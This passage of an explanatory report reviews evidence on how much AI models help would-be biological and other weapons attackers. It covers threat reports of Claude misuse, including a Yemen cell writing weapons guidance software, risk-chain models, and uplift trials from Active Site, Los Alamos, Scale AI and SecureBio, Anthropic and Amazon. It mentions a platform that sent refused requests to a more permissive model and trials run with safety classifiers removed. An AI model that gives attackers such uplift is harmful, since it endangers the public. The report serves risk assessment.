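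A cell in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for weapons. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic found that the actors in its weapons-software cases already had the relevant hardware and expertise. The Yemen cell needed programmers, and rating it simply as "skilled" or "unskilled" would not have shown that Claude filled that need.

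Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and did not present them as typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

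Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts that had enough detail about what the user had done. If the most skilled attackers are good at hiding, many of them are missing from the 832, and skill could matter more among attackers in general than among those Anthropic caught.

Anthropic's five biology cases suggest that this concern is justified. The company thinks that users who openly state malicious intent are often unsophisticated, because a careful user can present each request as ordinary research. The cases involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. If intent is hard to judge even with the full conversations, a count of detected misuse will mostly capture careless users.

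Threat reports are also limited as evidence of marginal risk because they record what attackers did with a model, not what they would have done without it. In one of the biology cases, a platform that resold access to virologists in unsupported regions sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Without Claude, these users would still have had the competitor's model, so an assessor who credited Claude with everything they achieved would overstate its effect.

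Google's security firm Mandiant sees a different sample of attackers, because it investigates break-ins for the victims, whatever tools the intruder used. Its 2026 report, which Zhang used to set the time tiers, gives a median of 14 days between intrusion and detection in 2025. About 42% of intruders were present for a week or less, and about 12% for more than six months. These times are measured only until a defender notices the intruder, so they depend on the defenders' vigilance as well as the attackers' patience. They also leave out undiscovered intrusions.

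### Expert judgement and the missing attacks

Assessors ask experts when there are too few records to go on. Five experienced forecasters and six subject specialists reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates of the chance that a lone attacker would start an epidemic. Their median was 0.1% a year without further AI progress, close to Righetti's 0.15%, but their typical range ran from 0.01% to 1%. The agreement between the median and Righetti's figure is weaker support than it seems, because the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's work and may have anchored on its numbers. Such estimates are also slow to check against experience, because even if the true figure were 1% a year, a decade would most likely pass without such an epidemic.

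Experts also disagree about why there have been so few biological attacks. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk, part II* attributes this mostly to the limits of technology, and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if they could. In CTC at West Point's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy gives several reasons. Most people inherit a cultural prohibition against using biology as a weapon. Beginners have a lot to learn, and then they also need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and can't get from a recipe. Fear of being caught may stop others who have both the motive and the ability.

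These explanations are all consistent with an absence of attacks but imply very different effects from a release, so that absence cannot, on its own, show that a release is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try each year and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.001 a year. It is also 0.001 if only one person tries and has a one-in-a-thousand chance. If a new model raises everyone's chance to 1%, expected successes rise to ten a year with 1,000 attempts, but only to 0.01 with one. If deterrence holds attackers back, the effect depends on whether the model helps them avoid detection, and better laboratory advice may change little.

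### Many novices or a few experts?

Assessors can't study every kind of attacker, and they disagree about where to look first. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, offer a model that makes the disagreement easier to follow. They treat a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. Weak actors are far more numerous than powerful ones, but have a lower chance at each step. In simplified form, the expected number of successful attacks from actors of power $x$ is

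$$N(x)\, i(x)\, s(x)^n,$$

where $N(x)$ is the number of such actors, $i(x)$ the share who intend harm, $s(x)$ their chance of completing a step and $n$ the number of steps.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 weak actors with harmful intent each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step of an attack, and ten powerful ones each have a 90% chance. If the attack takes six steps, the weak actors can expect 0.01 successes in total and the powerful ones 5.3. If it takes only three, the weak actors can expect ten and the powerful ones 7.3. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that powerful actors are the most likely culprits, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls.

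An AI model could have a similar effect by making steps easier. If it raised the weak actors' chance of success from 10% to 50% at just one of the six steps, they could expect only 0.05 successes. If it did so at all six, they could expect 156. The ten powerful actors could never have more than ten successes, however good the model was.

The best argument for studying novices is that a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include one of the very rare people who want a worldwide catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* quotes in order to criticise, expects the spread of biotechnology to enlarge that pool by a factor of thousands or millions.

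Sceptics doubt that novices will get far enough for their numbers to matter. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) classed the fear that amateur biology would equip bioterrorists as a myth. Many novices would also give up. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers prepared to work for a month, only about 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Most of them would therefore gain nothing from a model that took a long time to turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

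Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, makes a more radical objection based on another of Sandberg and Nelson's results, that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits most actors. Montague argues that to cause a global catastrophe, an attacker needs a new agent that spreads well, and nobody can calculate from an agent's design how it will spread among real people. Attackers would have to test it, which Montague considers tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. AI would not help, because the necessary data doesn't exist. On this view, only a well-resourced group that sets out to do harm could succeed, and a model that helped novices with the laboratory work would not remove the main barrier.

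How strong this objection is depends on the size of the disaster. Righetti counts any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people and includes attackers who use a known virus. He estimates that a released virus has about a 20% chance of causing such an epidemic. Montague argues that a known disease such as smallpox would be met with known vaccines and a prompt response. The 20% is uncertain because Righetti found no public estimate to start from. If the real chance were close to zero, the number of novices who could make a virus would hardly matter.

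The argument for studying experts first is that people who already know what to ask, and can spot a bad answer, will benefit from a better model before beginners do. Some past attackers and suspects also had advanced training. Aum had members with graduate degrees, and Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, was a senior biodefence researcher. If developers wait until a model helps novices, they may miss an earlier period when it already helped people who needed only one more piece of knowledge.

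Righetti's estimates show how both sides could be right. Righetti uses the same logic as the risk-chain model, with separate figures for three groups. In the scenario below, AI coaches people in laboratory work and attack planning. Righetti estimates the number of people in each group and their chance of making a virus in a laboratory. The shares of risk are rounded products of Righetti's central estimates.

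| Group | People | Chance of laboratory success | Share of risk before | Share of risk after | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 70% | 18% | 10% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 23% | 63% | 69% |
| Everyone else with the means to try | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 8% | 19% | 21% |

Righetti puts the total risk of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year before AI coaching is available and about 1% after. PhDs account for most of the risk at first because they are much more likely to succeed than science graduates and are assumed to be ten times as likely per person to try. With coaching, the graduates account for most of the risk and for more than two-thirds of the increase, which is the part that matters for marginal risk. Righetti assumes that people outside the PhD group become twice as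 likely to try, and their share would be smaller without that assumption.

But if an earlier model doubled the PhDs' laboratory success and did nothing for anyone else, the annual risk would rise by about 70% on the same figures. A trial that recruited only novices would show no effect.

A developer has reason to test experts early, while a model's help is still too advanced for beginners to use, and to put more effort into testing people with partial training as models improve. Complete beginners, the group most often imagined in this debate, rank second in Righetti's figures, behind science graduates, even after AI coaching. That ranking depends heavily on the rise from 1% to 11% among the graduates, which Righetti assumed for the scenario and only a laboratory trial could measure.

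## What have uplift trials found?

Righetti assumed that AI coaching would raise science graduates' chance of making a virus from 1% to 11%. Researchers can check assumptions like this with uplift trials. In biology, the results have depended heavily on the task. Novices using AI models from mid-2025 answered difficult biology questions correctly more than three times as often as novices with only the internet. In a laboratory, however, novices using these models completed a demanding series of tasks no more often than those without them.

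### How a trial measures uplift

In a *randomised controlled trial*, participants are randomly assigned either to use the model or to join a control group, which in most of these trials has the internet but no AI. If participants chose their own group, the keenest might all pick the model, and nobody could tell whether the model or their enthusiasm explained a better result. Random assignment tends to balance such differences between the groups, and does so more reliably in larger trials.

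The researchers also need an outcome measure, such as whether a participant's cells are still alive or the score experts give a written plan. Careful researchers register the measure in advance, so that they can't pick whichever one shows the largest effect after seeing the results. They also hide from the graders which group each piece of work came from, but they can't hide it from the participants, who know whether they have a chatbot.

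Let $p_0$ be the share of the control group that succeeds and $p_1$ the share of the group with the model. Researchers state the effect in three ways:

$$\text{difference} = p_1 - p_0, \qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Statisticians use "risk" to mean the chance of any outcome, including a success. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1.

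Active Site, an American research nonprofit, asked novices to grow human cells and keep them healthy. Of the 77 participants with AI models, 53 succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 without (55.3%). The difference is 13.6 percentage points. The risk ratio is 1.25, so the success rate was about a quarter higher with the models. The odds of success rose from 42:34 to 53:24, which gives an odds ratio of 1.79. A reader who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would think the models had raised the success rate by 79%.

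The odds ratio and the risk ratio are close when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 2% has a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02. A rise from 40% to 80% also has a risk ratio of 2, but its odds ratio is 6. Researchers still report odds ratios because the usual statistical models for yes-or-no outcomes produce them.

The difference in success rates matters most for marginal risk. A risk ratio of 1.25 means about 138 extra successes in 1,000 attempts if the baseline success rate was 55.3%, but only 2.5 if it was 1%.

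Small trials can also produce large effects by luck, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects consistent with the data. If the interval for a ratio includes 1, the trial hasn't ruled out that the model made no difference.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The early trials tested only work on paper. In 2024, RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was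 statistically significant. RAND's result applies to models from summer 2023, and both studies are now mostly of historical interest.

A good plan is also of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argued that answering the strongest sceptics would probably require trials of physical work. Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

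The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About half were studying biological subjects. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The control group could use search engines, textbooks, scientific papers and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The other group had all of this plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

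Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, and their only instructions were a statement of each goal and basic safety training. They had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. After a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, they could work on growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The first three made up the core workflow, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used safe, unrelated materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

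Couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples from both groups and shuffled them together, so the graders couldn't tell which group a sample came from. The team lowered the standard for the virus task after the trial ended, but before it knew which participants were in which group, so it could not have chosen the new standard to favour either group. The team counted participants who dropped out as failures.

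| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Difference | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | +4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | +13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 12% | 18% | +6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | +3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
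| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **−1.4 points** | **0.79 (0.24–2.62)** |

Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core workflow as their main outcome. Five people in the control group completed it, and four in the group with models did. The ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval running from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. The result is therefore compatible with models hindering participants, having no effect or helping substantially. With so few successes, two more among the people with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

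The team had expected far more successes. It chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. The specialists and experienced forecasters it surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. At the control group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So the result is fairly good evidence against the very large effect many people expected, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

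Hong and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from all five tasks. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related but not identical, and allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that access to AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85% that the true effect is positive. For completing the core workflow, they estimated a multiplier of 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35). This analysis uses much more of the data than the main outcome does, but the team planned it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome would have had if more people had succeeded.

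Participants with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of participants with models than without them completed each step except the last one in assembling DNA. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people reach a later step was between 81% and 96%. Participants with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier on average.

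The cell task produced the clearest sign of uplift. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less reliable than one that includes every participant, because the people who stayed in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other. But similar numbers left each group, which makes a large distortion less likely. A bigger concern is that Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that at least one difference would look significant by luck.

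### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot trial run by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days on a common procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

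On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without. The risk ratio is 3 and the odds ratio is 6, but if ChatGPT had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without had completed the procedure. When the researchers tested the samples for the protein itself, they found it in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without.

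Staff also helped participants who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the procedure look easier for the control group than it really was.

They conclude that a trial needs a task that few or none of the control group can complete. If most people can complete it without the model, the model has little room to help. Active Site had the opposite problem, since its core workflow was so hard that almost nobody in either group finished. A trial is most informative when the task's difficulty is between these extremes, but researchers can't be sure how hard a task is until a fair number of people have tried it. Active Site ran pilot tests and consulted experts, but was still far too optimistic about how well participants would do.

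Romero-Severson and colleagues also doubt that trials like theirs should aim for statistical significance. They argue that participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers would learn more from recording exactly where people go wrong and how the model changes that. A developer can use such records to see which kind of help matters. But an assessor still needs many participants to estimate $p'$, the chance of success with the release.

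### Questions on a computer

Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested novices on biology tasks they could do on a computer. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people and gave them problems from eight collections, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory technique to long design and programming exercises. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved task. Those with AI access could use several leading models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Active Site's participants had models of the same generation.

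The participants with models did better on seven of the eight collections. Across all eight, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

That description is misleading, because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the accuracy figures fit that reading better. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16 times from 5%, it would have reached about 21%. To convert an odds ratio into a risk ratio, one needs the control group's success rate:

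$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{odds ratio}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 \times \text{odds ratio}}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.05$, an odds ratio of 4.16 becomes a risk ratio of 3.6. Dividing the rounded accuracies, 17% by 5%, gives 3.4, so the novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as the control group. The risk ratio is not much lower than the odds ratio because the control group's accuracy was so low. If the control group had answered half the questions correctly, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise from 50% to 81%, a risk ratio of 1.6.

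The gains varied widely. Average scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about working with human pathogens. On one programming task they rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, but on another, nobody in either group scored any points.

The collection that showed no benefit was a long virology design exercise, in which the control group averaged 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. Everyone received the main scientific paper on the method before starting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to contribute because participants no longer had to search for the right literature. If they are right, giving the control group that one paper removed most of the uplift. An assessor whose baseline leaves out something attackers can easily find may therefore overstate the effect of a release.

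Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with models did better than experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. In virology problem-solving, for instance, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison therefore shows that novices with models can reach scores that would once have suggested expertise, but not that they would outperform an expert given the same amount of time.

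The evidence for uplift is less precise than the number of questions suggests, because ten people without a scientific background answered nearly all the shorter ones. They alternated between working with models and without them, which lets researchers compare each person with themselves, but ten people are a small sample of novices. Only the 47 people who did the longer exercises were randomly assigned to work with or without models. The ten were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues note that this gave them little reason to cheat by secretly using AI, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a frustrating question when they had only a search engine. Even so, the gap is too large and appears on too many tests for these problems to explain it easily.

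### Written plans

In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, instead of answering set questions. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the trial for Claude Opus 4 used groups of eight to ten contractors, and the accountancy firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

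Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic's assessment of the model also included expert testing and written virology tasks. The trial result contributed to the company's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards.

The figure of 2.53 is a ratio of average marks, so it isn't comparable with Active Site's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates. A ratio of marks depends partly on which steps the examiners mark. In a hypothetical trial where the control group averages 20 out of 100 and the model group 50, the ratio is 2.5. If ten of those marks were for easy steps that everyone got right, and the examiners dropped them, the averages would be 10 and 40 and the ratio would be 4, although nobody's plan had changed. Higher marks also don't always mean a higher chance of success, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain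 one mistake that would make it fail.

Anthropic's later trials recruited people with more training, which matters because a model may help experts before it helps beginners. In a trial for Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, and those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. This ratio isn't directly comparable to the 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, because the participants and task were different, and experts start with higher scores, which leaves less room for a large ratio.

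Anthropic ran two trials for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to a limited group in 2026. In the first, participants were again asked for a virology protocol. Those with the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's report. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with a version of the new model set up as an agent. The trial used both the internet and Anthropic's previous model as baselines, so it could show what AI added and how much of that was new to the latest model.

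In the second trial, biologists without weapons expertise were asked to plan a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, reports that the graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and credible in practice. The model tended to over-engineer plans and was poor at telling feasible ones from infeasible ones. Together, the two trials suggest that an expert with a strong model makes fewer mistakes in a defined technical task, but may still fail at choosing and organising a whole project.

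Gupta and colleagues at Amazon published a larger study of written plans in July 2026, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had 527 participants. The 139 who worked on biology had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some planned with the internet alone, some also had an unreleased Amazon model, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The design tested separately whether the model helps people start a plan and whether it helps them improve one.

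Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. To count as material, the improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and cover at least a tenth of the marking scale, for both new and revised plans. The result therefore doesn't rule out a smaller effect, or one limited to improving existing plans. By the same definition, the study did find material uplift for radiological weapons. Amazon changed the model and its filters in response, and reports that a retest no longer found material uplift.

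Trials that ask for written plans have produced different results, which complicates any simple contrast between paper and laboratory trials. Anthropic and Amazon both asked people for written plans involving biological weapons. Anthropic reported large gains, but Amazon found no gains in biology that it considered material. The two trials used different models, participants, scenarios and marking schemes, and we can't tell from the published results which of these differences mattered most.

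Companies also don't rely on trials alone. Anthropic has since drawn on several kinds of evidence to conclude that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the company's assessment of a later model, urges Anthropic to run larger human evaluations. The review also notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training obtain known weapons. The open question for those models is how much they could help experts.

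### Why the laboratory and computer results differ

Active Site estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task, while Scale AI and SecureBio's results imply about 3.5 for computer-based tasks. The models were from the same generation, so better AI can't explain the gap.

Different success rates in the control groups explain part of the gap between the two trials' ratios. In Active Site's cell task, 55.3% of the control group succeeded, so even a model that made everyone succeed would have produced a ratio of only 1.81. Scale AI and SecureBio's control group answered so few questions correctly that a twentyfold increase was possible. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because the estimated ratios for Active Site's two lowest-scoring individual tasks were still below 1.6.

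The uncertainty is also large. Active Site's interval ends at 2.62. Scale AI and SecureBio's interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3 when converted from odds ratios to risk ratios at a 5% baseline, so the two overlap slightly, although the published odds-ratio interval begins at 2.63. The real gap could therefore be much smaller than the central estimates suggest, though it is unlikely to be zero.

The most obvious practical difference is that participants in the computer study could use a model's answer directly. About 80% of those with models asked for the answer to a question at some point, and they needed only a correct reply. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the instructions. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to see whether the cells look healthy, which are easier to learn from a demonstration than a description. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube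 as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Still, hands-on skill can't be the whole explanation, since growing cells was the core task that models most clearly helped with. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard for novices because people usually learn it from a mentor. But more than half the control group managed it without a model, and the models gave useful step-by-step instructions to many of the participants who had access to them.

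Models helped least with assembling DNA, where their mistakes were mostly intellectual. Participants needed them to analyse genetic sequences and recommend particular materials, and the models often got both wrong. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to request the correct ones. In an early version of the trial in Los Alamos, a ChatGPT model that could see and talk repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

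A mistake of this kind does more damage in a laboratory than on a test, because one wrong ingredient can ruin several days' work and every step that follows, while a wrong answer loses only one mark. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can judge a model's advice and ask better follow-up questions, while beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what is missing. In the computer study, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but the same habit would have hurt them when a model recommended the wrong materials.

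People in both studies also got less from the models than they might have. Active Site's participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used the models. 40% never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so encouraging people to use AI more might do little unless they also learned to use it better. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

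Zhang and colleagues could measure this shortfall directly in the computer study because they also gave many of the questions to the models alone. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On a broader test of practical research skills, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The novices had often overruled or misread model answers that were better than their own, or had failed to ask for them. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, novices with models scored higher than the best model alone, 27.8% to 21.1%.

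Participants used the models poorly in both studies, so poor use alone can't explain why the effect was smaller in the laboratory. In the computer-based study, novices gained a great deal despite using the models badly, so practice or better software could increase their uplift further. In the laboratory, better use might have helped with problems caused by vague questions or missing photographs, but it would not have corrected a model that didn't know the right materials.

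The time participants had may also matter. Active Site's control group had eight weeks to learn from videos and their own failures, while nobody in the computer study had more than 13 hours for a task. If people can eventually learn a skill without AI, a model will speed them up before it increases the number who succeed. Models saved six days in growing cells, which fits this idea. So does the gap at Los Alamos, which narrowed between the first and second attempts, although that result comes from very few people.

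These trials also didn't test trained biologists doing laboratory work, which would be the most informative test of what trained attackers could do. Both laboratory trials recruited novices, and Anthropic's trials with PhD biologists assessed only what they wrote. Trained biologists already have the manual skills that the novices lacked and are more likely to catch a model's mistakes, so a model could help them more in the laboratory than it helped the novices. The gains could also be smaller, because trained biologists can do more of the work without help. Active Site names PhD students among the groups that future laboratory trials could test.

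## How far can a trial result be carried over to real attackers?

Volunteers in an uplift trial work on harmless tasks with models that newer ones soon replace. An assessor has to use the result to estimate how much one particular release would help real attackers. Some differences between the trial and real attacks make the measured uplift too high, and others make it too low.

### The control group

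In most trials, the control group has the internet but no AI, so the comparison measures what AI adds to internet access. Because many attackers already have chatbots and open-weight models, the result overstates what the next release would add for them.

A trial with three groups could separate the two effects. The first group would have only the internet, the second would also have the best models attackers can already use, and the third would have the internet and the new model. If their success rates are $p_0$, $p_E$ and $p_N$, then

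$$p_N - p_0 = (p_E - p_0) + (p_N - p_E).$$

A two-group trial that compares the new model with the internet alone measures what existing AI adds together with what the release adds. Suppose 6% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 14% with existing models and 16% with the new one. The trial would measure an uplift of ten percentage points, although the release adds only two.

Gupta and colleagues list eleven studies of weapons uplift with human participants since 2023, including their own, and none has these three groups. Their own study had three groups, but used them to separate writing a plan from revising one. The size of the measured uplift depends on the comparison. In one trial on the list, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model Anthropic released alongside it, scored 1.70 times as high.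 If attackers already had Sonnet 4, Opus 4 would raise their scores by a factor of about 1.5.

Anthropic's first trial for Claude Mythos Preview came closest to the three-group design because it also had a group with Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's previous model is not necessarily the best one attackers could use, and the participants only wrote protocols. No published laboratory trial has used the design.

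One obstacle is the number of participants a trial needs. Researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap in the invented example at the usual level of significance. They would need about 5,000 in each group to detect the two-point gap between the existing models and the new one. Grading written plans would require fewer people, but the grades are weaker evidence about whether an attack would work.

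It is also becoming harder to keep the internet-only group from using AI. Active Site had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, on participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people in the control group still reported occasional use of AI tools. Such use makes uplift look smaller because the control group gets some of the model's help, but leaving those four out did not change Hong and colleagues' conclusions.

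People may also refuse to work without AI. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with software developers who submitted their own tasks. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI would probably have helped a lot, and METR thinks its estimate of how much AI helps is likely too low. A biology trial could similarly lose volunteers if people who rely on AI won't risk spending weeks in the control group.

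*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines and a template for stating a result, including the population, the type of AI access, the effect, the comparison and the study period. In this form, Active Site's main result would be roughly that, among novices in a stocked laboratory, eight weeks with leading models from mid-2025 multiplied the completion rate by 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), compared with internet access without AI. This wording makes clear that the result does not cover trained biologists or attackers who already use a chatbot. The paper also notes that many capability thresholds refer to an increase in human abilities without specifying whether the comparison group already has AI.

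### Few successes

A small number of successes makes an estimate easy to misread, although it doesn't bias the estimate. Active Site's interval excludes a tripling of the completion rate but not a doubling.

Forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% and 27%. Four successes among 77 people are very hard to reconcile with a true rate of 27%, so the trial is much stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval. Someone who reads "no significant difference" as "no uplift" may therefore underestimate the risk. Readers can also overestimate it, because when researchers run many small trials, the ones that reach significance tend to be those in which luck enlarged the effect.

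To prevent false alarms, *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter standard of significance for new claims about AI. A result should count as significant only if, were the model to have no effect, a result at least as extreme would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 200 trials, instead of the usual 1 in 20. Meeting this standard with the same chance of detecting a real effect takes about 70% more participants. The standard suits someone who wants to establish that a model helps. But a developer deciding whether a model is safe to publish should worry at least as much about missing a real effect, which the stricter standard makes more likely unless the trial is larger.

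Equivalence testing, which the guidelines also suggest, suits that decision better. Researchers decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data exclude an effect that large. Active Site's trial would have supported a finding that the models stayed below a limit of a threefold increase, but not below a limit of a twofold increase.

### Volunteers and attackers

Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study. A committed attacker might work harder than they did. More determination could have helped the control group catch up, or helped more of the model group finish, so the direction of this bias is unclear.

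Practice with AI is different because it helps only the group that has the models. An attacker could spend months learning to get better answers from them, far longer than the trial's four hours of training. Other people could also build software that makes a model easier to use in a laboratory. For both reasons, the trial probably understates uplift.

Other rules made uplift look larger. Besides barring forum posts, Active Site didn't let participants use email or messaging apps or study the tasks at home. An attacker without a model could do all of these things or pay an expert. The restrictions probably hurt the control group more, because people with models could still ask a chatbot.

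Removing the safety classifiers made the trial a fair test of an open-weight model. For a closed model, the trial overstates the help an attacker would get, unless the attacker can reliably defeat the safeguards.

Hong and colleagues found no clear differences in how much models helped participants with different levels of reasoning ability, biology experience or previous AI use. However, only the cell-growing task had enough successes for the comparison, and all the participants were novices, so the result provides little evidence about how much a trained biologist would gain.

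Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more advanced training, partly because they thought expertise would inflate the measured effect. Random assignment should prevent that, since experts in the control group would know as much as those given the model. Excluding experts is reasonable in a study of novices, but it means the finding of no material uplift in biology applies only to novices.

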